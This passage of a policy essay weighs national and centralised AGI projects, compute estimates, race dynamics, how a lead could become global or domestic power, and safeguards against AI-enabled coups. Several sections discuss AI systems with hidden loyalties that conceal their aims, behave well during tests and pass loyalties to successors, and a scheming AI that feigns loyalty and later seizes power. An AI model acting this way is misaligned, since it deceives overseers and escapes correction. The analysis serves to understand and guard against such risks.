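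These rules would shorten the first part of a government's response from months to hours, with no need for a leaked memo like the one in *AI 2027*. But Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for systems far more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A President who had founded it to beat China might not accept a pause. The design also leaves a larger problem, the concentration of power, for others to solve. The board would judge technical safety but not strategy, so it could forbid the training of a dangerous model but could not stop a government from using a safe one against its opponents.

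### What a state could add

The Apollo moon programme took 0.4 percent of American output in its peak year, the same share as the Manhattan Project, according to the Congressional Research Service. Epoch AI gives 0.8 percent for Apollo, but that figure covers all of NASA. The table converts these shares into today's money using Epoch's figure for the size of the economy. It also includes the amount that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, which Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results.

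| Programme | Share of national output | In today's dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo alone, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| All of NASA, peak year | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Four companies' plans for 2026 | 2.4% | $725 billion |

Four companies therefore planned to invest about six times as much in one year as a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost in its peak year. Some of that money pays for ordinary cloud computing, Amazon's warehouses and buildings abroad. But even if only a third went to AI in the United States, it would match NASA's share of GDP at the height of the moon programme. The Congressional Research Service puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion and of Apollo at $98 billion, in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly half since then, so the two together would cost about $180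 billion today, a quarter of what the four companies planned to invest in a single year.

In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much computing a national project could buy. It assumed that the project would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware, and that each dollar would buy 30 percent more computing every year. A 100-day training run could use about 1.2 × 10^29 calculations. Another estimate, based on sales by the chip company Nvidia, suggested that the project could have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 processors, enough for a run of 3 × 10^29 calculations. Epoch's overall estimate was 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch thought the government could supply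 this, for example by sending the project most of the output of gas plants due to open in 2027.

Roughly half of this gain needs no extra money. Epoch AI calculates that pooling the country's AI computers would give the largest project four to five times as much computing as it would otherwise have. The computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so pooling is worth about a year of growth. It is worth less in overall progress, because software improves too. Davidson and Houlden assume that effective compute, which includes software improvements, grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a 4.5-fold increase, or about two-thirds of an order of magnitude, takes about eight months. Pooling also provides this gain only once.

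The other year would have to come from spending more or building faster than the market. In 2025 Epoch AI already expected American buyers to spend an average of about $230 billion a year on AI hardware without a national project, nearly as much as NASA's peak share, so public money would add relatively little. But a state has authority that companies lack. It could put rival companies' computers under one organisation, make suppliers serve that organisation first, take over sites and power plants, and bring in the intelligence services. In the 1940s public money mattered too, because nobody else was going to pay for the factories.

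Government authority would not remove every delay. Epoch AI points out that developers usually work up to a huge training run through a series of smaller ones, which takes time however many chips they have. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, might also cut off the supply when the government most wanted a project.

### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make the most careful comparison of a single project with several. They use "Western" to mean mostly American, and ask what would change if the government merged the competing projects or closed all but one.

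The most obvious effect of a single project would be less racing between American companies. A company that delays a model for extra safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a single project would have no domestic competitor. But teams inside it might still compete, and the government could instead reduce racing by regulating companies. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for flaws in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

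Critics of the comparison reply that several projects also mean several chances for a disaster. If each of five projects had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a catastrophic AI, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23 percent. This chance would be lower if the projects used similar methods, because they would tend to succeed or fail together. A single project could also have a risk above 5 percent if nobody outside it could spot its mistakes.

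A single American project could either increase or reduce racing with China. A larger American lead would make it safer to slow down later, so Hadshar and Davidson accept that speeding up now might reduce racing when it matters most. But China might respond by centralising too, trying harder to steal American model weights or blockading Taiwan. A large government project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive. If its leaders had justified it as a way to beat China, they would find it politically harder to pause, however large their lead.

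China could offset much of the benefit of pooling by doing the same. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that China will keep about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power and gradually gather it into a single national effort. If the largest Chinese developer now has a quarter of the country's AI computing power, pooling would quadruple its share, nearly the same gain as the American project would get. The United States would still have far more computing power in total, but the ratio between the two leading projects would hardly change.

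Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. Competing companies have the expertise to recognise each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good systems to keep their customers, which puts capable AI in many hands. A single project would face neither pressure, and it would be closer to the government because a President can give more attention to one project than to each of five. Rules could help by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But while a company has to share its products to avoid bankruptcy, a state project would share them only as long as its rules required it to, and it might become powerful enough to ignore the rules.

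Aschenbrenner thinks leaving the companies alone would be more dangerous, because the head of a private company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained a heavily armed American state for centuries. That record is good, but it depends partly on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and AI might do their jobs. His argument is also weaker against regulated companies, because a law could limit what an executive may do with a model without giving the President control of it.

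Model weights would probably be harder to steal from a single project than from several companies. The project would have fewer systems to defend and the best protection the government could offer, while a thief facing several companies could pick the weakest. But the project would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and with more effort. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. The government could also provide or require strong security at every company instead of centralising. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising would do more to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China, which has the skill and a strong motive to keep trying.

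*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that data centres built from parts now on the market could contain components that China has tampered with, a problem that better guards would not solve. Moving the supply chains to the United States would take years, so a single project would have to either accept suspect parts or wait for clean ones and lose the time it had gained by pooling resources.

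### A tentative verdict and the replies to it

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but they stress their uncertainty and say that anyone confident in the benefits of centralising should be less so. They doubt it would do much to prevent an AI takeover, because they expect China to speed up and think the government could regulate racing at home. They also doubt it would make the United States much more likely to win.

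The most serious reply is that this verdict depends on how likely one thinks people are to lose control of AI. A project's leaders can become dictators only if they can control what they have built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that centralising would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter and add five percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Centralising would then be worth doing only if the takeover risk started above 20 percent. It would remove ten points of takeover risk if that risk started at 40 percent, but only two if it started at 8 percent. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent and acknowledge that they have not modelled the trade-off.

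This calculation depends on how often a merged project would pause, as well as on their low estimate of takeover risk. If the project paused less often because it was racing China, centralising might not reduce the risk at all, and someone who thought a takeover very likely would have even more reason to oppose centralising. The safety case for centralising therefore needs a reason to expect that the project would slow down, and the commission's 2024 recommendation doesn't give one.

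Another reply is that Hadshar and Davidson mostly compare one project with several at the same date, but the danger depends more on what AI can do than on the year. If pooling brought AGI eight months sooner, the project would have eight fewer months to secure its weights and solve alignment. Comparing the options at the same level of ability makes centralising look worse on this point, unless the project used the time it gained to pause.

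Some critics instead expect centralising to slow progress, which they count in its favour. They cite nuclear fusion, where government money went largely to one type of reactor, the tokamak, and researchers neglected other designs. The example is weak evidence, because fusion may have been slow just because it was hard. But it does show why Epoch's extra year is uncertain. The estimate is based on the number of computers, and a project with one official research plan might use them less effectively.

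Hadshar and Davidson think that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They also suggest arrangements between a single project and several separate ones. A central project could do only the expensive initial training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as the best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep their own projects but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

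They also suggest requiring the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, as it has recently, the rivals would be at most about a year behind. The rule would limit the company's lead without shutting down anyone's project, but thieves could then steal the weights from more places.

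### Whether a race would defeat its own purpose

Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if this is true, the race is also extremely dangerous. If the winner could dominate everyone, a rival that expected to lose would have good reason to attack first. Racing would also leave both sides less time to make sure they could control what they were building. And even if the United States won and kept control, the people in charge would have enough power to threaten American democracy.

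They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning but races if it expects the other to. The following invented values show how good each outcome is for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| The United States races | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that China holds back, restraint is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is better when p is above one half. The United States would want good ways to check what China was doing, because better evidence could change its decision. But if racing while China held back were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever China did, and more trust would not change the decision.

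The disagreement is therefore largely about that one number. Aschenbrenner expects a well-run project to control its AI, protect it from theft and hand civilian uses back to companies, which makes winning look attractive. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the winner could do all this in a hurry. Their argument is convincing if the leaders on both sides share those doubts, but a President who trusted his own project would not see a trust dilemma.

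*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that if a state made an open bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage it before the race ended. A rival could start with spying, then secretly degrade training runs, hack power supplies or computers, and finally bomb the data centres. Because each side could do this to the other, neither could safely make the bid. The authors call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in a similar one. They object to a Manhattan Project for AI because a huge, conspicuous compound would alarm China and give it a target.

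Deterrence of this kind requires the rival to notice the bid in time. A new seven-gigawatt site would be hard to hide, but a software intelligence explosion could happen on existing computers. The rival would then have to learn about it from spies, perhaps within a few months. It would also need to be able to stop the project, not just delay it, but stolen or copied weights could survive the destruction of a data centre. A state that was unsure might attack too early, and bombing the territory of a nuclear power could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

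China would have the same reason to sabotage a private company as a centralised project if either was about to gain a decisive advantage. Centralising would mainly make the intention to gain that advantage clearer and put more of the computers under one command. A government might reduce the danger by letting China verify that it was not seeking dominance, but that is hard to combine with the secrecy Aschenbrenner wants.

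### The claim that a project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner's main claim is that the government will take over AGI development whether or not anyone recommends it. If he is right, arguing about one project or several is a waste of time, and people should work on making the one project safe. Hadshar and Davidson agree that this would follow, but they don't accept that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs would reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. American competition law also discourages monopolies. The government could get what it needs for national security by buying from several companies, as it does with aircraft.

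Most military technology has developed in a largely open industry, with only the last few steps of making weapons kept secret. Tanks and missiles depend on electricity, for example, but the United States never put the electricity industry into a secret national project. If AI is a general input that each user has to adapt, an army could protect its own applications in the same way.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* discusses that argument and includes the reply that AI, like the bomb, has a choke point. Enriching uranium was the hard step, and whoever controlled it controlled the weapon. Training a leading model requires a vast computing cluster and methods that few researchers know, so a government could watch or seize both. Electricity has no comparable step. An AI that could do almost any task would also need much less adaptation than electricity does, so an enemy who stole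 it would gain more than a raw material.

The strength of the choke point depends on how far other models lag behind. Aschenbrenner expected models that anyone can download to fall a couple of years behind the best. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his major predictions and finds three on track, four still open or too early to grade, and one clearly wrong. The wrong one is his expectation that open models would fade. If a model close to the best is free to download, seizing the leading companies gives a government much less control over the technology. It could still control the newest systems, which matter most during a fast takeoff, but only until others caught up.

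*Against Aschenbrenner* also objects that the essay, though presented as a description, makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. If American officials believe that a race is unavoidable, they have less reason to look for an agreement, and Chinese officials who read the same essay have more reason to prepare. The dates Aschenbrenner gave have not yet passed, and even if a project did begin in 2027, that would not prove it had been inevitable.

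### What the United States and China have started

The Genesis Mission is the American programme that most resembles these proposals in name. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order put the Department of Energy in charge of a platform combining government supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. Scientists would use it for research in fields such as fusion, new materials and biotechnology. The department says it aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

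The department announced over $320 million of related investments in December 2025 and agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. In February 2026 it published a list of 26 scientific challenges, and in March it invited applications for another $293 million. Together, these sums are about half of one percent of the $122 billion that would match the Manhattan Project's peak year. One planned supercomputer, Solstice, is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Even if each chip is as powerful as two or three H100s, Solstice would have about 1 percent of the computing power in Epoch's national project. The order gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to show the platform working on at least one challenge.

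The Genesis Mission applies AI to science. It is not an AGI project, because it does not try to build the most capable general system. The companies working with the government stay independent, keep their own models and compete with each other. The Mission could still make a later AGI project easier, because it is giving the Department of Energy secure computers, a legal framework for sharing data and experience with the companies. A future President would need much more money and authority to turn it into the single project Aschenbrenner describes.

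China's 2017 national AI strategy set the goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In January 2025 state investors set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion. As a share of the American economy, that is about a fifteenth of the Manhattan Project at its peak. The largest current programme, AI Plus, began in August 2025 and promotes adoption. It aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The five-year plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 continues the policy.

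Some Chinese state money goes directly towards AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with support from the city and national governments, aims to build it. But the best-known Chinese models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which compete with each other and release many of their models for anyone to download. The government would be unlikely to allow this if it were trying to keep a decisive advantage to itself.

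China could probably centralise faster than the United States, since the Communist Party already has great influence over Chinese companies. But critics of the commission's 2024 recommendation complained that it offered little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, and China's public programmes since then have mostly aimed to spread AI through the economy. Either country might have a secret project. A small one could escape notice for years, but one the size Epoch described would be harder to hide because it would use more electricity than New York City.

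## How a leading project could turn its advantage into power

A project that got far enough ahead in AI could gain power over other states, and the people running it could gain power over their own. Either can happen without the other, because power abroad depends mostly on the size of the lead, while power at home depends more on whose orders the AI follows. The American atomic monopoly gave the United States some influence over other countries but did not help any general take over the government. A president with an army of obedient robots might abolish elections even if the United States had no lead over China.

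### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects improve their AI at the same steady pace, and one is three months ahead. The leader automates AI research and then progresses ten times as fast. Its rival, still at the old pace, reaches the same point three months later. By then the leader has made further progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. It is still three months ahead on the calendar, but the technological gap is ten times as large.

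The table continues the example, assuming that the rival also becomes ten times faster once it automates its research and that software reaches its limits after 60 months' worth of progress. Progress is measured in months from the point of automation, so the rival starts at −3.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
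| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 8 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 9 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

As long as the rival follows the same path three months behind, the gap equals the progress the leader made in the last three months. The gap would keep widening if progress kept speeding up, but it closes when progress slows. The advantage is temporary unless the leader uses the time to do something lasting. In the example, the advantage is at its largest for only three months.

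A tenfold pace is high but within the range that Davidson and Houlden consider possible. If research sped up only threefold, the three-month lead would amount to nine months of progress.

The example also assumes that the rival has to discover everything for itself. Theft could close the gap at once, or leave the rival ten months of progress behind if the stolen copy was a month old. Published methods also help rivals catch up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that did better the more computing power it used on a question. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of this effect, and that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

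A shortage of hardware would shrink the gap by slowing the leader's research. Slow manufacturing would limit how much the leader could gain from its advantage. The leader might design a new weapon in weeks, but if the factory takes two years to build, starting construction three months before its rivals would still put it only three months ahead. The leader could also try to prolong its lead. Forethought mentions buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules and sabotaging rivals.

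### How long leads have lasted

So far, competitors have caught up quickly. For about a year, GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many test scores into one. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks. Chinese models have been further behind. Epoch AI found that they trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that the best models anyone can download have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026.

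These figures are good evidence against a lasting monopoly at the present pace, but weaker evidence if progress speeds up. If progress were ten times faster, a seven-week lead would be worth about 16 months of progress at the earlier rate, and a seven-month lead nearly six years. The figures also cover only models that companies have released or described, and a company whose AI was speeding up its research might prefer to keep its newest system to itself.

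American companies are so evenly matched that several might automate research within weeks of each other, which would make it hard for one of them to dominate the rest. The United States has a longer lead over China than any American company has over its domestic rivals. A project that took over all the American companies would inherit that longer lead and have no close domestic rival.

### Software, chips and factories

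How much the leader could do alone depends on what the acceleration needs. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two feedback loops to the familiar one in software. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research at chip designers such as Nvidia, chip manufacturers such as TSMC, and makers of chip-making machines such as ASML. Better chips run more capable AI, which designs still better chips. In the chip-production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

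They expect AI to automate software research first, because AI companies have their own data about that work and it takes place entirely on computers. Chip researchers often pass on their knowledge from master to apprentice, and they have to test ideas with physical experiments. Automating factories requires advanced robots, and robotics has been slow to progress. Because the later loops would add to the earlier ones, the paper distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion:

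| Explosion | What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Training a model: about three months | about 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly American |
| AI-technology | Software and chip designs | Making a new stock of chips: many months | about 75% | The same owners, with influence for suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
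| Full-stack | Software, chip designs and chip production | Building chip factories: years | about 90% | All of these, plus mining, energy and construction in many countries |

Davidson and colleagues call the numbers very rough, and the chances ignore obstacles such as regulation and war. They estimate that the full-stack explosion is the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design then makes growth faster. It also has the most room to continue. They estimate that software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, better chips by six more, and more factories by another five before energy on Earth ran short.

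A software explosion concentrates power because the leader needs little from anyone else. A company that already has the chips could go from automated research to superintelligence without buying more, so foreign suppliers could not stop it by refusing to sell. In an AI-technology explosion, the leader would need TSMC to make the new designs and ASML to keep improving the chipmaking machines, so both could ask for something in return. A full-stack explosion would need more mines, power stations and building land than any single company or country has.

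A full-stack explosion would spread power across more countries, but not necessarily more democratic ones. Davidson and colleagues expect China and Saudi Arabia to do relatively well, because they can expand their industry quickly and their regulations allow it. Authoritarian governments might also be able to make their people consume less while the factories are being built.

The three kinds of explosion could also follow one another. In one of the paper's scenarios, software improves quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then stalls, and further progress has to wait for chips and factories. Suppliers would then have time to bargain. In another, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI speeds up chip-making and construction before progress slows. The leader might then be able to replace some of its suppliers, or at least negotiate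 with far better advice than the suppliers had. Even an explosion that eventually involved the whole industrial base could leave power concentrated if the software stage went far enough first.

### From the first AGI to a world government

In the most extreme outcome, the first project to build AGI gradually becomes a world government without anyone having planned it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work in progress, explains how this could happen. Someone has to decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and approve any changes. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board would control systems that might automate almost the entire economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence.

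The board would be a government in practice, even if it didn't call itself one, because no other institution could overrule it on anything it cared about. It could still hand power back, for instance by publishing the model or giving the weights to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

Turning a lead into power requires people to be able to align the AI, since a board cannot rule through a system it does not control. It also requires the intelligence explosion to be fast enough to open a large gap over rivals, to last long enough to make the leader's AI far more capable, and to depend so little on outsiders that few of them could interrupt it. Forethought says only that present evidence cannot rule out such an explosion, not that one is likely.

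The project would also succeed only if no one stopped it. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has an army, can watch what the company does and can take it over. If a government ran the project, restraining it would fall to other countries. They could threaten war, or withhold chip-making equipment until they received a copy of the model. Withholding equipment would be a strong threat if the project still needed better chips, but it might achieve nothing in a software explosion.

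According to Forethought's note, taking this scenario seriously makes a government-led project look better than a private one. If a company's AI obeyed the chief executive, he might become a dictator. If it obeyed the board and the largest shareholders, a small, unelected part of society would run the world. Democratic governments at least have experience and some legitimacy in governing. The note presents this as one consideration among many. It doesn't resolve the problem that a government strong enough to take over the leading company would also end up with its AI, and there might be nobody left who could restrain the government.

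### Growing faster than everyone else

A leading country might dominate the others without threatening them. At present, a country with eight times another's output keeps that ratio if both grow at the same rate. But if AI and robots could do all the work, countries could use their output to make more workers, and growth might get faster as an economy got larger. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* uses a simple formula for this, where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant:

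output = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Under this formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose two groups of countries do not trade with each other. The first starts with an output of 60 and growth of 6 percent a year, and the second starts with an output of 40 and growth of 4 percent a year.

| Year | Larger group's output | Smaller group's output | Larger group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
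| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later the formula would give the larger group infinite output, so it can only apply before physical limits set in. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much. But the example shows how a country could go from a modest majority to near-total dominance without breaking international law.

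Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could outgrow it if they traded freely among themselves. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest alone. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, since a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would bring it to about 70 percent. It also notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive because no country can make advanced chips alone, but if output fell to a third of its previous level everywhere, the leader would still be ahead.

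The objection that Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the technology. The United States might have the best AI, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere. The most profitable use of American AI in Germany, for example, would be to show German workers how to build robots in German factories. The robots and much of the knowledge would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making some of their most profitable sales. Copying might lag far behind, though, if human engineers were still taking apart a machine that the leader's AI had already replaced with a newer one.

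Forethought thinks a government would make such an effort only in unusual circumstances. A group of allies might do it to keep authoritarian countries behind, by extending existing export controls on chips. Or a small group might first seize power at home, ending democracy there, and then use that power to block the trade that would help other countries catch up.

A lack of physical means is an even bigger obstacle for a single company. The world has about $400 trillion of machinery, buildings and other physical capital. If a company acquired $1 trillion of it and could double that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI is one doubling a year, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. At that rate, it would take more than eight and a half years to overtake the rest of the world. The author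 later judged faster doubling more plausible, because a software explosion might come before the industrial expansion. Even so, a government would have to let the company build an industrial base larger than the country's own.

Expanding into space could make a temporary advantage permanent, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country used a brief lead to claim the energy and materials of the solar system, it could stay dominant even after rivals had copied its technology. Other countries would have good reason to object, but by then they might be too weak for their objections to matter.

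### Power without consent

Seizing power at home is easier in one respect, because a small group would only need to control one country's institutions. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), focusing on AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as planning, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. Such AI was far beyond what existed when they wrote.

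Even a dictator depends on other people, who can refuse to cooperate. He needs soldiers to obey him, officials to carry out his decisions, and workers to keep the economy running. Military coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. An officer planning a coup therefore has to persuade many people, any of whom might report him.

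If AI did these jobs, whoever controlled the AI would not have to persuade people to do them. A strike would have little effect if machines could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped him, so he would not depend on them later. Only part of the army would have to consist of machines, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army could not or did not intervene.

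AI workers could become loyal to one leader without anyone intending a coup. Suppose a country facing a possible war buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The president is the commander-in-chief, so he has a reasonable argument that they should obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. Years later, a president gives an illegal order, and some of the robots obey it. A government could create the same problem in its civil service by replacing officials with AI that puts the leader's instructions first.

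An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army or a ministry while working for someone else. In experiments, researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, but the deception is crude, and a developer would find it hard to put into a major product without colleagues noticing. It would be easier if AI had replaced most of those colleagues. A compromised system that helped to build its successor could pass the loyalty on, so a careful inspection of the final product when the army bought it might come several generations too late.

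A few people might instead get exclusive access to the strongest systems. This would be dangerous even if the government and army used no AI, because it would give one group far better advice and technical help than its opponents. Companies use new models internally before the public can. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, about three months after developing it. If progress became ten times faster, the same delay would leave the public behind by what used to be 30 months of progress. Senior executives might also be able to demand access without the usual monitoring, and a head of state could cite national security to get it.

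These dangers reinforce each other. A chief executive whose AI researchers obeyed only him could have them build hidden loyalties into the next system. Someone with exclusive access could get expert help making the government's AI loyal to him, while the people meant to stop him would rely on weaker advisers.

### What centralising would change

A centralised project would make each of these problems worse. If one project supplied nearly all the government's AI, whoever decided how that AI should handle conflicting orders would decide it for both the civil service and the army. If there were several suppliers, a president who wanted to influence that decision would need each of them to agree.

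Hidden loyalties would become harder to detect because nobody outside the project would understand its AI systems well enough to inspect them. The project's own AI could inspect them, but it might be compromised too. If there were several comparable projects, each could use its systems to monitor the others'.

Exclusive access would also become more likely, because competition would no longer push the project to share its best models. *AI-Enabled Coups* illustrates this with a fictional American project, launched in 2030, whose director replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him. He eventually uses it to overthrow the President, who was supposed to be in charge. The story is not evidence that this would happen, but it points to a weakness in the case for centralising, because a government that takes control of AI could later lose that control.

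Forethought's report on coups accepts that centralising may sometimes be justified, because it might reduce other dangers. If a government does centralise, the report recommends that the legislature and courts oversee the project and that no official be able to direct it alone.

### Rules, access and audits

The report proposes that AI should follow the law and refuse to help anyone evade security or insert a hidden loyalty into an AI system. Government AI should not serve a political party. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Large operations might therefore need approval from several officials, and an army should buy its systems from developers who rely on different AI projects. The report also suggests an off switch that works without the AI's cooperation and, more tentatively, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens.

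Sharing access to a system is meant to stop one group from getting a large advantage. How widely to share it depends on what the system can do. The report recommends giving the public access to the system's general advice on strategy where possible, and otherwise giving it to all the main parties, the executive, the legislature and outside auditors. People who protect important computer systems should get access to its hacking skills first, under supervision. Weapons research is too dangerous to share widely, so several parts of government should oversee it.

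Independent auditors would check whether the rules were actually in force. They would need to examine the model, its training data and the code that produced it, because a system with a hidden loyalty might behave perfectly during a test. Developers would divide their work among teams, record how people used the AI, and protect it even from their own senior executives. Employees who reported misconduct would have legal protection.

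The rules are hard to write because somebody has to interpret them. If AI followed the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writer could claim to have intended almost anything. If it deferred to a committee or a court, that body could take power by issuing absurd rulings. Courts can't do this today because soldiers and officials would ignore them. If AI interpreted the text by itself, someone might find a loophole that no human official would have accepted. The report does not solve this problem, but it recommends testing models against a huge number of unlikely and extreme cases before anyone relies on them.

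### Whether the safeguards would survive

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power, but they think the protections would still help. A leader who sees no opportunity for a coup may never consider one, and removing a well-known safeguard would alert other people. They also argue that even powerful people should want such rules now, before they know who will be able to break them.

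That argument weakens as the lead grows. Once a leader knows he has the strongest AI, he no longer needs the rules to protect him from rivals, just as the winner of an international race would no longer need an agreement to share. The safeguards therefore have to be in place before then, and some would last longer than others.

A rule that AI must refuse illegal orders lasts only until someone with enough authority retrains the AI. Auditors can do nothing if the project locks them out. A court can order the project to let them back in, but if robots have replaced the police and soldiers, enforcing that order depends on the rules the robots follow, which the project may already have changed.

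Giving several institutions their own AI is more robust, because a president cannot remove it just by changing the project's rules. But the institutions would need continual updates. If AI progress were ten times faster than before, a legislature that received a copy but no updates would, after three months, be behind by what used to be 30 months of progress. It would also need its own computers and staff to run the AI. An army with several AI suppliers has a similar advantage. If one supplier's systems tried to stage a coup, the others could resist, but only if they were about as capable and did not share the same flaw.

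The most dependable protection may be to keep enough people in positions where they can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest putting human officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general could command a large force only through them. This would preserve some of the protection democracies have now, but it would also make the army slower, and a government that feared a faster enemy would be under pressure to remove those officers from the chain of command.

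### When the leaders are not in control either

All of this assumes that the AI does what the project's leaders want. If it were obviously misaligned, few people would trust it with a coup. A system that hides its own aims and pretends to be loyal is more dangerous. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that a small group might use such a system to take power and later lose that power to the AI.

By then the group would have made this much easier. To avoid depending on other people, it would have replaced the soldiers, officials and researchers who might have noticed a problem with the AI or stopped it. It might also have shut out the auditors, who could have found the AI's hidden aims while looking for hidden loyalties.

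Protecting against a human coup can conflict with keeping AI under control. To refuse illegal orders, a military AI would sometimes have to disobey a general who insisted they were legal. But an AI that can decide when to disobey is harder to correct if its judgement is bad. An off switch controlled by several people would help with both dangers, since no single leader could disable the switch and the AI would have no say in its use.

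## International projects

An international project would divide control of the most capable AI among several governments, so that no president or chief executive could command it alone. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. The negotiations failed because countries disagreed about which side should make concessions first and which countries could outvote others. Anyone designing a joint AI project has to settle the same two questions.

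### The attempt to share atomic energy

In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the second most senior official in the State Department, took charge of a committee on the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led its board of consultants, and Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the board's ideas. The board wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report in under two months.

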